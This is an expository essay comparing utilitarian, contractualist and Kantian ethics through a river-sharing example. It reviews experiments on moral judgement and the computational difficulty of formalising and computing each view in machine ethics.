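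Harsanyi replied in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975). He imagines a New Yorker with a tedious, badly paid job who is offered a much better one in Chicago, but has to fly there to take it. The worst outcome of accepting is death in a plane crash, so under maximin she should stay at home, however small the risk. He also imagines two patients with pneumonia and enough medicine for only one. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. Under maximin the cancer patient gets the medicine, because he is worse off.

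Rawls can set both examples aside, since he meant the rule only for a society's basic institutions. But this limit doesn't explain why reasoning that is absurd in a hospital should be right for a constitution. The better explanation is that a flight to Chicago doesn't meet Rawls's conditions for using the rule, though the choice of a constitution may.

A formula that *Intuitions of Compromise* takes from the economist Hervé Moulin helps to show how far apart they are. In its standard form, we choose the plan that maximises the sum, over everyone affected, of

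u(x)^(1 − α) / (1 − α),

using the logarithm of u(x) when α is 1. The number α measures aversion to inequality. At 0 we get the utilitarian total, and at 1 we get the same ranking as from multiplying everyone's payoffs. As α increases without limit, the ranking approaches maximin. With the river's payoffs, the exemption is best until α reaches about 0.49, and the equal rota is best from then on. The weighted rota is never best, because it has the same total as the equal rota and divides it less evenly.

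Behind the veil, we can also read α as the chooser's caution. Rawls then wants far more caution than Harsanyi, and intermediate levels are possible. Harsanyi insists on 0 because his utilities already include whatever caution people have, so raising α would count it twice. This holds only if the payoffs are utilities of this kind. If they measure welfare in some other way, his argument doesn't settle α, and the dispute about the veil becomes the earlier dispute about what Harsanyi's numbers measure.

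### Parfit's Triple Theory

Derek Parfit made the most ambitious attempt to show that the three lead to the same answer in *On What Matters* (2011). He described Kantians, consequentialists and contractualists as climbing the same mountain from different sides, an image Le Pargneux recounts in *Contractualist Moral Cognition* (2025). Consequentialists judge by outcomes, and utilitarians are consequentialists who measure outcomes by total welfare.

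Parfit begins by revising Kant. He asks which principles everyone could rationally will everyone to accept, instead of testing the maxim an agent happens to have. This avoids the worry about which description of an act belongs in the maxim, because what the agent had in mind no longer matters.

He then calls principles "optimific" if everyone's accepting them would make things go best. He thinks each of us has an impartial reason to want things to go best, and that this reason is strong enough that even people who would lose under the optimific principles could rationally choose them. Any other principles would be impartially worse and would also impose a serious loss on somebody, who therefore could not rationally choose them. If this is right, the optimific principles are the only ones that everyone could rationally will.

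Parfit argues that the optimific principles also pass Scanlon's test, because anyone who rejected them would have to propose others, and somebody else would have a stronger objection to those. He concludes that an act is wrong just when it is forbidden by principles that are "optimific, uniquely universally willable, and not reasonably rejectable".

The argument depends heavily on what a person who loses could rationally choose. Parfit thinks it can be rational to give up your life to save several strangers, though it can also be rational not to. This is plausible when the strangers have so much to gain. But suppose the principle with the best results favours the exemption. Middle and Lower would each have to accept half of what they would get from the equal rota, for a slightly larger total. It is much less clear that this small improvement gives them enough reason to agree.

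Parfit could answer that the exemption need not be best. His formula leaves open what makes things go best, so someone who thinks equality makes an outcome better could say the equal rota makes things go best. But then a utilitarian and an egalitarian can both accept the Triple Theory and still choose different plans.

Scanlon resists the last step for another reason. In his theory, people may object to a principle only on behalf of single individuals, so they cannot add together many people's complaints. Parfit wanted him to drop this restriction. It matters a good deal to the convergence, because optimific principles may impose a large loss on one person to give many others small gains.

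Susan Wolf questioned Parfit's whole project in "Hiking the Range", a commentary printed with his book. She thinks the three traditions respond to different values, such as autonomy and welfare, and doubts that we need a single principle to combine them. Even if Parfit succeeds, he leaves out act utilitarians and Gauthier's bargainers. Act utilitarians judge each act separately, so they will break the best rule when breaking it does more good. Gauthier's bargainers don't recognise impartial reasons, so they have no reason to follow Parfit's argument.

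### What remains in dispute

Hare and Harsanyi rely on interpersonal comparison. A chooser who may wake up in any village has to decide whether thirst in Lower is worse than a smaller harvest in Upper, and by how much. Nash's rule and Kant's test don't need this comparison. The economist Ken Binmore, whose work Le Pargneux reviews, believes people make such comparisons using standards from their culture. Standards within a society tend to converge over time. This may explain why neighbours often agree about who needs water most, but it doesn't settle which of two villages with different standards should give way.

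Bargaining power affects the outcome under Nash's rule but not behind Rawls's veil. The arguments for convergence can't show whether Nash or Rawls is right, because they all assume someone who gives every position equal concern. Contractarians like Gauthier ask why Upper should adopt that standpoint.

Another dispute is about whether many small harms can together outweigh one person's great harm. Scanlon describes a worker trapped under electrical equipment at a television station, who is in great pain and can be freed only if the station interrupts a World Cup match that millions are watching. He thinks we should free the worker at once, however many viewers there are. A utilitarian can agree in practice, but must accept that the combined annoyance of some number of viewers would outweigh the pain.

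One contract method can agree with utilitarianism where another does not. Suppose a water scheme would take one rich household from 12 points to 2 and raise each of 200 others from 5 to 5.1. Every household's fallback is 1 point. The others gain 20 points in total, so a utilitarian approves. Scanlon compares the household's loss of 10 with each other household's gain of 0.1, and lets the household object. Nash's rule, which maximizes the product of everyone's gains over their fallback, also favors the scheme. The rich household's gain over its fallback falls from 11 to 1, which divides the product by 11, but the other households' gains multiply it by about 140. The scheme would pass under Nash's rule if only 98 households gained, while a utilitarian would need 101.

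The views also judge different things, so they could disagree even if they always chose the same plan. If the villages adopted the equal rota because a clerk had forged Lower's signature, the same water would still reach the same fields, so a utilitarian would object only if the forgery had bad effects, such as making people distrust the next agreement. A contractarian would say that Lower never agreed and so has no agreement to keep. Kant might accept the rota but would reject the clerk's maxim. These differences may not matter when the villages are choosing a plan, but they will if Lower discovers the forgery and closes its account with the others.

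### What people choose

The sum and the product often recommend the same thing. *Intuitions of Compromise* compares them on existing collections of moral choices. They disagreed in 1,521 of 98,694 cases (about 1.5 per cent) from Value Kaleidoscope, which weighs the values for and against everyday actions, and in 89 of 12,600 (about 0.7 per cent) from the Moral Machine project on driverless cars. The paper treats these figures as rough, because the rate depends heavily on how one turns a case into numbers. In scenarios generated at random from a wide range of payoffs, the two methods disagreed about 17 per cent of the time.

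They then asked people to choose between proposals in cases where the methods disagree. The participants, American adults recruited through an online marketplace for small jobs, imagined that their local health department wanted advice on three proposals. Each proposal affected three equally large groups, for example by adding years to their lives or reducing the cost of a medical visit. In one case, the first proposal would save the first group 51 dollars a visit and the other two groups 1 dollar each. The second would save the first group 1 dollar and the others 101 each, and the third would save every group 51. The second proposal has the largest sum, 203 against 153 for the third. The third has the largest product, 132,651 against 10,201 for the second.

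The researchers asked participants for the "best compromise". Some saw only the numbers. Others also saw a chart whose areas represented the sums, a chart whose volumes represented the products, or both. Each condition had 102 people and produced 216 responses to cases where the methods disagreed.

| Visual aid | Chose the product's proposal | Chose the sum's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Area chart | 76% | 12% |
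| Volume chart | 67% | 18% |
| Both charts | 73% | 11% |
| None | 54% | 17% |

Participants preferred the product to the sum by a wide margin, even when their chart illustrated the sum. Many seem to have found the numbers confusing without a chart. When both methods recommended the same proposal, only 42 per cent of responses without a chart matched it, compared with 64 to 76 per cent with one. People also preferred the product to maximin, and to a version of the sum with a penalty for inequality, however large the penalty. Earlier experiments by Justin Bruner, and by Norman Frohlich and colleagues, had found that people preferred the greatest total to maximin. Together these results suggest that most people want more equality than the sum produces, but less than Rawls's maximin does.

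But they don't show that people think as contractualists. As the researchers point out, maximising a product is the same as maximising a sum of logarithms. Someone who adds up welfare and thinks the first 50 dollars help a person more than the next 50 could therefore make the same choices. The study included outcomes other than money to make the result more general, but people may also think that each extra year of life or cut in waiting time matters less than the one before. Everyone had the same fallback, so participants never had to decide whether a stronger party deserved more. The word "compromise" may also have encouraged them to look for a middle option.

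The researchers gave the same cases to language models, replacing the charts with written instructions for calculating the sum or the product. When the two methods disagreed, GPT-4 favoured the product even more strongly than people did. When the methods agreed, it often failed to choose the proposal that both recommended. In the set of cases used for the table, it did better than chance only with the instructions for the product, but in the randomly generated set it did so throughout. Claude 3 behaved similarly, and smaller models were closer to guessing. All of these models are now several generations old, so we can learn little about current ones from these results.

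### What if everyone felt free to do it?

*The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2020) studied acts that do harm only if many people do them. In its main story, 20 vacationers fish in a lake, and a new hook would let each of them catch far more. Nothing bad happens if fewer than three people use it, but the fish die out if more than seven do. John wants to use the hook and knows nobody else will.

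John's act has the same outcome whatever the others would have liked to do. But if people universalise, they should care how many others would use the hook if they felt free to. The researchers chose this question because imagining everybody doing the same thing gives absurd results. If everyone became a dentist, society would collapse, but everyone can feel free to become one because most people don't want to.

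In their model, the probability that someone finds the act acceptable is

1 / (1 + e^(τ(U(0) − U(nᵢ)) + β)).

U(0) is how well things go if nobody acts, and U(nᵢ) is how well they go if everyone interested in acting does so. τ measures how strongly the person responds to the difference, and β measures whether they lean towards approval or disapproval when there is no difference. The act becomes less acceptable as the imagined result gets worse, even if that result will never happen.

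When none of the others wanted the hook, 76 per cent of participants thought John could use it, but only 44 per cent thought so when all the others wanted it and had decided not to use it because they were worried about the fish. To test whether participants were just following the example of those who held back, the researchers told another group that the others were committed to traditional fishing, and varied only whether the hook could harm the lake. Approval was 93 per cent when no number of hooks would do harm and 51 per cent when more than five would.

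The researchers also tested whose interests people had in mind. In this scenario, John runs a tour boat and could use a new motor oil that would increase his profits, but would kill the fish if too many fishermen used it too. John doesn't need the fish, so his maxim wouldn't defeat its own purpose if everyone acted on it. On Korsgaard's reading, it would therefore pass Kant's first test. Approval still fell from 71 to 42 per cent when the fishermen were interested in the oil. People who universalised seem to have been thinking of everyone who used the lake.

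Many participants didn't universalise. In a later study that asked each person about several levels of interest, 55 per cent always approved of John's act and 18 per cent never did. Only the other 27 per cent changed their answers, and their approval fell most sharply around the number at which the fish would die out. The researchers excluded many people for failing questions about the story, including half of the 700 in this study. Children aged 4 to 11 showed a similar pattern in simpler stories, such as one about taking stones from a path, but about four in five of those who heard two stories gave the same answer to both.

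Levine and colleagues note that the universalisers might be asking which rule would be best for everyone, as some utilitarians do, or which rule everyone would agree to, as contractualists do. In the hook case, both questions have the same answer, so these results don't show which philosophical view the universalisers hold.

### When one party needs the deal more

Other experiments do separate the views by giving the parties unequal bargaining power. Le Pargneux and Cushman ran five of them with 3,025 Americans in *Moral Judgment Is Sensitive to Bargaining Power*. In one story, Frank has dropped his wedding ring down a well and Sam has dropped a cheap watch. One of them has to climb down and get muddy while the other holds the rope. Participants thought it more appropriate for Sam to ask Frank to climb down than for Frank to ask Sam. In general, they gave more leeway to whoever needed the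 deal less, and how much less didn't seem to matter.

This looks like support for Gauthier over Rawls, but Frank also has more to gain. Participants may have thought that whoever benefits most should do the unpleasant work, rather than that Sam should be rewarded for his power. The last experiment varied what the parties could do without a deal, but the ambiguity remains because someone with worse alternatives also gains more from a deal.

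Whether people favour the stronger party depends on the situation. In *How the logic of bargaining shapes moral judgments about resource divisions*, Roberts-Gaal, Le Pargneux and Cushman asked outsiders for the morally best way to split a fixed amount of money. The outsiders overwhelmingly favoured the party in the stronger position when the parties were negotiating or could trade with somebody else, but favoured equality or the worse-off party when the money was a donation. The preprint *Hard bargains and even splits* reports a similar contrast across several cultures.

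### Why these judgements do not settle which view is right

Even if everyone in the three villages thought that the hamlet below Lower had no claim to water, they could be mistaken. Surveys measure only what people believe about right and wrong. But philosophers can't ignore those beliefs. Rawls and many others test a principle against their judgements about particular cases and revise whichever seems less secure. If almost nobody could accept a principle after careful thought, there would be good reason to doubt it.

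Surveys are less useful for choosing between principles that philosophers have already adjusted in this way. Le Pargneux observes that moral theories are often designed to fit our ordinary judgements, at least in simple cases, so we should expect each of them to do well there. In harder cases the judgements conflict. Before the villagers could use the experiments on bargaining power, they would have to decide whether sharing a river is more like striking a deal or dividing a gift, which is the dispute they wanted the evidence to settle. Upper will say it is a deal, and Lower may say that nobody made the river, so nobody should profit from living upstream.

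Where the judgements come from also matters. Le Pargneux describes a theory by Jean-Baptiste André and colleagues that our moral sense evolved because people needed others to choose them as partners. The theory predicts that we will favour the division with the largest product of gains. If the theory is true, we would favour that division whether or not it was right. Binmore thinks that a society's standards of fairness also reflect "historical accidents frozen into the power structure". For example, Lower's farmers might accept longer turns for Upper because their grandparents had no choice.

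A contractarian may welcome such explanations, since on that view morality exists to make cooperation possible, and a sense of fairness that evolved for cooperation is likely to serve that purpose well. A utilitarian will trust that sense of fairness least about the hamlet, because the hamlet was never a useful partner to anyone.

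## Why testing a universal rule is hard to compute

A machine can often apply a rule very quickly once somebody has written it down. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019), in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, asked how a planning program, such as the one in a household robot, could judge whether a plan is morally permissible. They describe a situation as a list of facts, for example that a gate is open or that a field is dry. Actions change these facts, and some events happen on their own at fixed times. Somebody also has to give every action and fact a number for its moral value, with negative numbers for bad ones.

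The program then tests a finished plan against a principle. Deontological principles judge an action by its kind, whatever its results. Stenseke reports how hard the tests are to compute, citing the journal version of the study from 2020.

| Principle | The plan is permissible if | Difficulty of deciding |
|---|---|---|
| Deontological | None of its actions has a negative value | Linear time |
| Do no harm | Every bad fact at the end would still hold whichever of the plan's actions we left out | co-NP-complete |
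| Utilitarian | No other state that the agent could reach has a higher total value | PSPACE-complete |

For a plan with 30 actions, the deontological test takes 30 look-ups. The harm test is much harder because an action's effects can depend on the other actions. Suppose the plan opens two gates, either of which would dry out Lower's field. The field still dries out if we leave out one opening, but not if we leave out both, so the plan did cause the harm. To rule out every such combination, the program may have to consider more than a billion selections of actions. If somebody names a selection that reveals the harm, it is easy to check that the plan fails. Problems where we can check a "no" quickly in this way make up the class co-NP, and the hardest of them have no fast method unless P = NP. The utilitarian test compares the plan's result with everything that any other sequence of actions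 could bring about.

This helps universalists, who also judge by rules, less than it seems to, because in this setting someone has already judged the actions before the program starts. Lindner and colleagues use two versions of the trolley problem. In one, a bystander can pull a lever to divert a runaway tram from five people to one. In the other, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a bridge into the tram's path. The deontological test permits pulling the lever and forbids pushing the man because the researchers gave pulling a value of 0 and pushing a value of −1, so the test doesn't show why pushing is worse.

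The deontological test is also quick only because it checks a plan that already exists. Finding a plan that reaches a goal without any forbidden action is an ordinary planning problem with some of the actions removed, and planning problems of this kind are PSPACE-complete too.

Stenseke separates applying a rule from justifying it. A machine that stores the right action for every situation can respond in a single step, though it may need an enormous memory. But somebody has to make sure it recognises each situation correctly, and that the stored action is right every time the situation comes up. "Do not harm others" is fairly easy to apply in a driverless car, where it mostly means avoiding collisions, but a robot in a classroom could hurt a child in more ways than anyone could list. People find laws easier to follow, partly because lawmakers write them for ordinary adults, and partly because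 lawyers and judges work out the difficult cases.

A universalist also has to justify the rule, by showing that it is one anybody could accept or will.

### Three versions of the Golden Rule

The Golden Rule is to treat others as we would like them to treat us. It is a simple way to justify an action. Stenseke examines three versions of it.

In the first version, people consult only their own preferences. If Upper's council has n possible actions and p preferences, it needs at most n × p checks to find which actions it would accept from somebody else. With three plans and ten preferences, that is at most 30 checks. The council only has to know what it wants and how each plan would affect it. But this version works badly when people want different things. As Kant noticed, a judge who followed it could never send anyone to prison, because he wouldn't want to go there himself.

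The second version uses other people's preferences. With o other people, the number of checks rises to n × p × o, so the council needs 18,000 checks if 600 other people live along the river. Stenseke calculates that with two actions and five preferences for each of eight billion people, the test would take 80 billion checks. A computer making a billion checks a second would finish in 80 seconds.

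The arithmetic is therefore still easy, but it is hard to find out what everyone wants and how each action would affect it. Rautenbach and Keet (2020), in *Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories*, guess that a simple record of one person's moral values, detailed enough for any situation, would fill gigabytes. The preferences may also conflict. Upper prefers the exemption and Lower prefers the equal rota, so if a plan has to satisfy everyone, perhaps none will pass. To choose one anyway, the council would have to add up the preferences or bargain over them, and it would then be using one of the other two methods.

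Several philosophers have argued that the Golden Rule concerns how we treat people in general rather than single actions. Under Stenseke's third version, we should therefore apply the rule to our general behaviour as we would want others to apply it to theirs. Upper now has to consider both what Lower wants and how Lower would like Upper to weigh those wishes against things like past promises or the needs of the hamlet downstream.

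Stenseke gives no bound for this version because it isn't clear what to count. The amount of computation depends on everything a person might do and on how people reason, so we would first need an exact description of a normal adult mind. It also depends on what we expect of others. A completely selfish man who expects everyone else to be selfish can finish at once, since he will help nobody and expect no help, but someone who believes that everybody matters equally has much more to think about.

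The difficulty here is in specifying the question, and it doesn't prove that the third version would take exponential time. For machines, we could make the question more exact by treating a way of behaving as a program, but then it becomes undecidable in general. If a machine runs a long calculation and opens Upper's sluice only when the calculation finishes, predicting whether such machines will ever open the sluice is the halting problem again. A designer can avoid this by building only machines whose behaviour is simple enough to check.

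Stenseke also considers a more sceptical argument, based on a theorem by Henry Rice. It says that no algorithm can correctly answer a question about what a program computes for every program, unless the answer is the same for all of them. Stenseke suggests that, by analogy, no moral language can be decidable as long as people disagree about what moral words mean. The analogy is weak, because people can disagree about which question to ask even if a computer could easily answer each one. Upper may think that "greedy" means taking more than you need, and Lower that it means taking more than your neighbours. Either would be easy to check with an accurate water meter and some facts about crops.

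### Predicting a world that does not exist

Kant's test asks what would happen if everyone acted on a maxim. Rautenbach and Keet consider this "very computationally expensive" because it means constructing an imaginary world and working out what it would be like. They don't prove this, but the test does require knowledge that the maxim doesn't contain.

*Taking Principles Seriously* (Kim, Hooker and Donaldson, 2021) gives the example of someone who steals a watch from an open display because he wants it and can get away with it. If everyone stole in these circumstances, shops would install better security, and he could no longer get away with it. We can't deduce this from the idea of theft, because it depends on what shopkeepers would do. The paper suggests asking them.

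The other example is an ambulance driver who uses the siren whenever it would shorten the journey, even without an emergency. If every ambulance did this, other drivers might ignore sirens, and the siren would no longer save any time. So whether the ambulance driver's plan passes the test depends on how patient other drivers are.

Asking people is a sensible start, but few shopkeepers have experienced a world where everyone steals. Their answers would also depend on how the police, the thieves and other shopkeepers responded. To predict where these responses would settle, we might have to find an equilibrium, which is often hard in itself.

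The river example hid this difficulty because its table of payoffs stated how each village fares if everyone draws freely. In a real valley, Middle might dig wells. Lower's farmers might move away, or they might come upstream and break Upper's sluice, and Upper might then hire guards. If the wells gave every village a bigger harvest than before, Upper's maxim would no longer defeat its own purpose.

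### What a logic can decide

Suppose somebody has made all the predictions and written them in a formal language. A computer still has to check whether they contradict the maxim, and how hard that is depends on the language.

Propositional logic joins whole statements with words such as "and", "or" and "not". It can express that Upper draws water and Middle doesn't. A computer can always check whether a set of such statements is consistent by trying every combination of true and false, though this may take exponential time. First-order logic adds "every" and "some", and relations between things. A universal law needs these because it applies to people nobody has listed, such as everyone who wants a bigger harvest.

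In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that first-order logic is undecidable. No algorithm can determine, for every first-order statement, whether it is valid, meaning true however we interpret its terms. Turing showed how to describe a computing machine in first-order logic, so that a method for deciding validity would also solve the halting problem, which is to determine which machines eventually stop.

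But half of the task is still possible. Kurt Gödel had already shown that every valid first-order statement has a proof, so a computer that goes through all possible proofs one by one will eventually find it. The same search will eventually find a contradiction between a maxim and its universal law if there is one. If there is none, the search may continue for ever, and at no point can we conclude that it has gone on long enough. A computer can therefore confirm in this way that a maxim fails Kant's test, but it has no general method for confirming that one passes. (In simple cases it can do so by describing a small world in which everyone acts on the maxim and nothing goes wrong.)

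We can avoid undecidability by using a weaker logic. If there are only three villages, "every village draws freely" just means that Upper, Middle and Lower do, and propositional logic is enough. Stenseke surveys several logics that people have used or might use for moral reasoning. One of them, by Guido Governatori and colleagues, is very limited so that it stays tractable. Others are modal logics, which can express that something is necessary or possible.

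| Logic | What it can express | Difficulty of its standard problem |
|---|---|---|
| Governatori's logic of permission | That a simple fact, or its negation, is obligatory or permitted | Polynomial time |
| Propositional logic | "And", "or", "not", "if" | NP-complete |
| Basic modal logic | "Necessarily" and "possibly" as well | PSPACE-complete |
| Modal logic with common knowledge | Also what everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on | EXPTIME-complete |
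| First-order logic | "Every", "some" and relations | Undecidable |

EXPTIME-complete problems are the hardest that a computer can solve in exponential time. Agreements often rely on common knowledge. For example, Lower may keep to the rota only because it knows that Upper knows the terms, and that Upper knows that Lower knows them. Governatori's logic can't express this, and it can express that everybody acts on a maxim only by naming each one. Adding agency can also make computation harder. In one logic designed to express who brings something about, even a restricted part is undecidable.

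All these results concern the hardest statements that a logic allows. A particular maxim may take only a few lines to test, as Kant's own examples do once someone supplies the relevant facts.

### Kant's test in formal logic

Several people have tried to write Kant's ethics in a form a computer could use. Kroy published a partial version in 1976, but Olson thinks it captured only a simple form of the Golden Rule. Powers discussed the idea in *Prospects for a Kantian Machine* (2006), from which Olson takes a warning about promises that applies to his own example below.

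Lindner and Bentzen (2018) described formalising Kant's universal law principle as an open problem, and instead formalised his principle about treating humanity as an end. With their method, a program can use a model of what an agent's actions cause to work out whether the agent uses somebody merely as a means. But a person has to supply the model and decide whom the action affects. Olson criticises their notion of being affected as informal and subjective.

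Kim and colleagues came closer to that principle. They write an agent's plan as C(a) ⇒ A(a), which means that agent a takes the reasons C to justify the action A. The plan passes only if the agent can rationally believe that the following could all be true together:

∀x (C(x) ⇒ A(x)), and C(a), and A(a).

In words, everyone has the same plan, the agent's reasons still apply, and the agent still acts. A computer can write out this statement for any plan, but whether it could be true has to be checked by observation. Kim and colleagues suggest that machine learning could help with this check, but they don't want a machine to learn its principles from people's behaviour, because it would also learn people's prejudices. They use the notation of modal logic but give no rules for deduction. A person therefore has to supply the evidence and the agent's reasons, and the reasons should be as general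 as possible. For instance, the thief's reasons should mention an item on display rather than a watch, because he would have taken anything else he liked.

Taken literally, their formula permits Upper's plan to draw freely when the others keep the rota, because it requires every village to have this plan but only Upper to act on it. To rule the plan out, somebody would have to find evidence that villages with such plans would stop keeping the rota, perhaps because none of them would trust the others.

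Singh's *Automated Kantian Ethics* (2022) formalised the universal law principle in a logic of conditional obligations. Like Olson, Singh used the practical reading that Korsgaard defends. Singh tested the formalisation in Isabelle, a program that helps people construct proofs and checks each step. Isabelle can derive what follows from a formula, but somebody has to enter the maxim and any facts about the world that the proof needs.

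### A false promise, step by step

Olson's Formula of the Universal Law Logic, published in 2026, contains general rules about what a rational agent wills, but no rules against particular actions such as lying or killing. Under these rules, a rational agent who wills something also wills whatever follows from it, never wills both a thing and its opposite, and, when acting for a purpose, takes the action to be a cause of that purpose.

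In his main example, Karli wants money to travel and considers getting it from Jan with a false promise to repay. Olson writes her maxim as

For(Does(Karli, falsePromise(Jan)), HasTravelMoney(Karli)).

To universalise it, he replaces the names with variables. Karli, who appears in the purpose, becomes "every agent". Jan, who appears only in the action, becomes "some agent". The result is

∀a (Wills(a, HasTravelMoney(a)) → ∃b Does(a, falsePromise(b))),

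which means that everyone who wills to have travel money makes a false promise to somebody. Olson then supplies three facts by hand:

- Somebody besides Karli wills to have travel money.
- A promise to repay gets a person travel money only if the one who receives the promise believes it.
- People believe promises to repay only if nobody in their world makes false ones.

The proof supposes that Karli wills both her maxim and the universal law.

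1. By the universal law and the first fact, somebody makes a false promise.
2. By the third fact, nobody believes promises to repay.
3. By the second fact, such promises don't get anyone travel money, and this includes Karli's promise to Jan.
4. Since Karli wills the universal law, she also wills this consequence of it. She therefore wills that her promise won't get her the money.
5. Since she also wills to act on her maxim, she wills that her promise will get her the money.
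6. A rational agent can't will both, so the maxim is impermissible.

Olson similarly proves that it is impermissible to murder a rival for a job, given that somebody else also wants the job. He also shows that Karli may not refuse all help to others for the sake of her leisure, because she must be alive to will anything and no one survives without help. The logic distinguishes the two kinds of contradiction, so it can also distinguish strict duties from wide ones. The result about Karli looks odd because obligations in this logic apply to an action together with its purpose. Olson therefore proves that she must help somebody in order to have leisure time, whereas Kant's duty to help others has no such purpose.

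The proof about promising is valid, but its third fact is far too strong. It implies that a single false promise would stop everybody from believing promises, whereas people break promises every day and others still lend them money. Following Powers, Olson warns that promising can survive some failures, and that "every" and "some" can't express how many. Olson hopes to add words such as "most" and "few" later. But if people believe promises as long as most are honest, one other person wanting travel money is no longer enough to destroy trust. Someone would have to estimate how many people would make false promises under the universal law, and how many it would take to destroy trust.

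Olson's logic is also undecidable, because it includes all the rules of first-order logic, which is itself undecidable, and allows any first-order statement as a purpose. By default, he counts a maxim as impermissible if nobody can prove it permissible. If a machine had to stop searching for a contradiction after an hour and then applied this default, it might forbid the villages from keeping an equal rota.

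### Who describes the maxim

Olson openly assumes that somebody has already formulated the maxim correctly. He points out that killing Jan is also "destroying a collection of cells", and that the logic might permit it under this description. The verdict depends just as much on the purpose. If Karli cuts Jan with a knife to get her job, the maxim fails, but if she is a surgeon who cuts a willing patient to save her life, it passes, since surgery would still save lives if every surgeon did this. Olson thinks this is an advantage over systems that forbid harm and then need a list of exceptions, but it also means that a wrong description can reverse the verdict.

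Philosophers have long disputed which description counts, and Olson concedes that finding it probably still requires moral judgement. None of the systems described here removes that need. Kim and colleagues want the most general reasons that the agent accepts, but somebody has to know those reasons to apply the test. The ambulance driver might say that he uses the siren to save time, or that he uses it to save time when a patient's life is in danger. If all ambulances followed the second plan, other drivers would probably still make way.

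A faster computer wouldn't solve this problem. Suppose Upper's farmers could mention or leave out any of 20 features of their situation, such as their dry soil or their position at the head of the river. They would have 1,048,576 possible maxims. A computer could test them all if each test was quick, but some would probably pass and others fail, and the farmers would still have to say truthfully which one they were acting on.

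## Why adding up welfare is hard to compute

Utilitarians need to know how each plan will affect everyone's welfare, not which maxim Upper's farmers are acting on. Once they know these effects, choosing a plan is easy. With three plans and three villages, they have only nine numbers to add up, three for each plan, and they pick the plan with the largest total.

Stenseke isolates this easy part by imagining an oracle that immediately reveals how good the outcome of any action would be. In his problem C1, an agent has n possible actions and wants the best one. It consults the oracle about each action and remembers the highest value so far. This takes five steps for each action and three more to start and finish, so 1,000 actions take 5,003 steps. In C2, each outcome has i values, such as pleasure, fairness and trust. If the agent simply adds these up, it consults the oracle n × i times, which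 is still very manageable.

### A program that did the sum

*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes a program called JEREMY that followed hedonistic act utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one likely to produce the most pleasure minus displeasure.

The user described each action and named everyone it affected. For each person, the user rated the effect on a five-level scale from "very pleasurable" to "very displeasurable" and chose one of three levels of likelihood. JEREMY converted the rating into a number from 2 to −2 and the likelihood into 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. For each action, it multiplied each person's two numbers and added up the results. It then displayed the action with the highest total, or several if they tied.

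Suppose someone enters the river plans into JEREMY and marks every effect as very likely. They might call 10 or 15 points very pleasurable, 6 somewhat pleasurable, and 3 or 4 neither pleasurable nor displeasurable. The equal rota scores 3 × 1 × 0.8 = 2.4, and the exemption scores 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. JEREMY would recommend the equal rota, although the exemption has the greater total welfare, because JEREMY's scale doesn't capture the full size of Upper's gain.

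Anderson and colleagues concluded that a machine could follow this theory at least as well as a person with the same data. This is believable, since machines are good at arithmetic, but JEREMY's user had already done most of the work. Gips, in *Towards the Ethical Robot*, writes that a robot that chooses by consequences needs a description of the situation, a way to generate possible actions, a way to predict their results, and a way to evaluate them. The user supplied the first three and estimated how much each person would like the outcome. Gips thinks it would be extremely difficult to write a program that predicts the effects of actions.

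Anderson and colleagues moved on from JEREMY for a different reason. They thought its theory could permit killing one person to save five, which most ethicists reject. Their next system, MedEthEx, weighed several duties against each other using a principle learned from ethicists' judgements about medical cases.

### When actions interact

So far the villages have chosen a single action. Suppose they can now line the canal, dig a pond, plant trees on the bank and build a weir, in any combination. The pond may be useless if the canal leaks, so they can't value each project separately. There are 4 ways to do one project, 6 to do two, 4 to do three and 1 to do all four, which makes 15 combinations to ask the oracle about.

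The order may matter too, since trees planted before the digging starts may not survive it. Each pair of projects has 2 possible orders, each set of three has 6, and all four together have 24. The total is 4 + 12 + 24 + 24 = 64.

Stenseke's problem C3 allows at most two actions, and C4 allows any number up to n.

| Projects available | At most two, any order | At most two, order matters | Any number, any order | Any number, order matters |
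|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 16 | 15 | 64 |
| 10 | 55 | 100 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 |
| 20 | 210 | 400 | 1,048,575 | about 6.6 × 10¹⁸ |

C3 grows with the square of the number of projects, so it stays tractable. C4 grows exponentially if the order of the projects doesn't matter and factorially if it does. For 20 projects, a computer that assessed a billion plans a second would need about a thousandth of a second if order doesn't matter and about 210 years if it does.

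If the oracle's answers follow no pattern, a program has to check every plan with it, because any unchecked plan might be the best. This is true whether or not P = NP. But real projects usually follow some pattern. If the 20 projects fall into ten pairs, and each project affects only its partner, the villages can settle one pair at a time and need only 30 answers instead of more than a million.

A simple pattern doesn't always make the best choice easy to compute. Suppose every project is worth one point, but certain pairs can't both go ahead because they need the same piece of land. The villages want the largest set of projects that contains none of those pairs. Listing the conflicts is easy, but finding the largest set is NP-hard.

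### Predicting what an action causes

Without the oracle, the villages have to predict the outcomes themselves. One common tool is a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects. Each variable has a table showing how likely it is to take each value, given the values of its direct causes. In Stenseke's example, a public holiday affects how many train operators are at work, which affects how stressed they are, which affects the chance of a runaway trolley.

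Some networks are easy to use. Suppose rain in the hills affects the level of the river, which affects the water in Lower's canal, which affects Lower's harvest. We can work out the chances of each river level from the chances of rain, then ignore the rain and use the river levels to work out the chances for the canal. For a chain of n variables with v possible values each, the number of steps grows in proportion to nv², so 30 yes-or-no variables take roughly 120 steps.

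Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference is NP-hard for networks in general. Suppose 30 gates are each independently as likely to be open as closed, and the harvest survives only if a long list of conditions all hold, such as "gate 3 is open or gate 8 is closed". The probability that it survives is the number of gate settings that meet every condition, divided by 2³⁰. This probability is above zero exactly when at least one setting meets every condition, so if we could always calculate it quickly, we could also quickly tell whether such a setting exists. That is the same problem as checking whether statements in propositional logic are consistent, which is NP-complete.

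A rough answer would often be enough, but Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximate inference is also NP-hard in general. Even an estimate within, say, half of the true probability would tell us whether that probability was zero, which is itself NP-hard to decide.

If a forecast only needs to be within a percentage point or so, a computer can simulate 10,000 seasons and count how many harvests survive. This works well when the villagers have no evidence to take into account, but it can fail when they do. If they have seen a combination of dry springs and full wells that occurs in one simulated season in a million, 10,000 simulations will probably contain no season like theirs. Dagum and Luby's hardness result applies to forecasts based on evidence like this, even with a generous margin of error.

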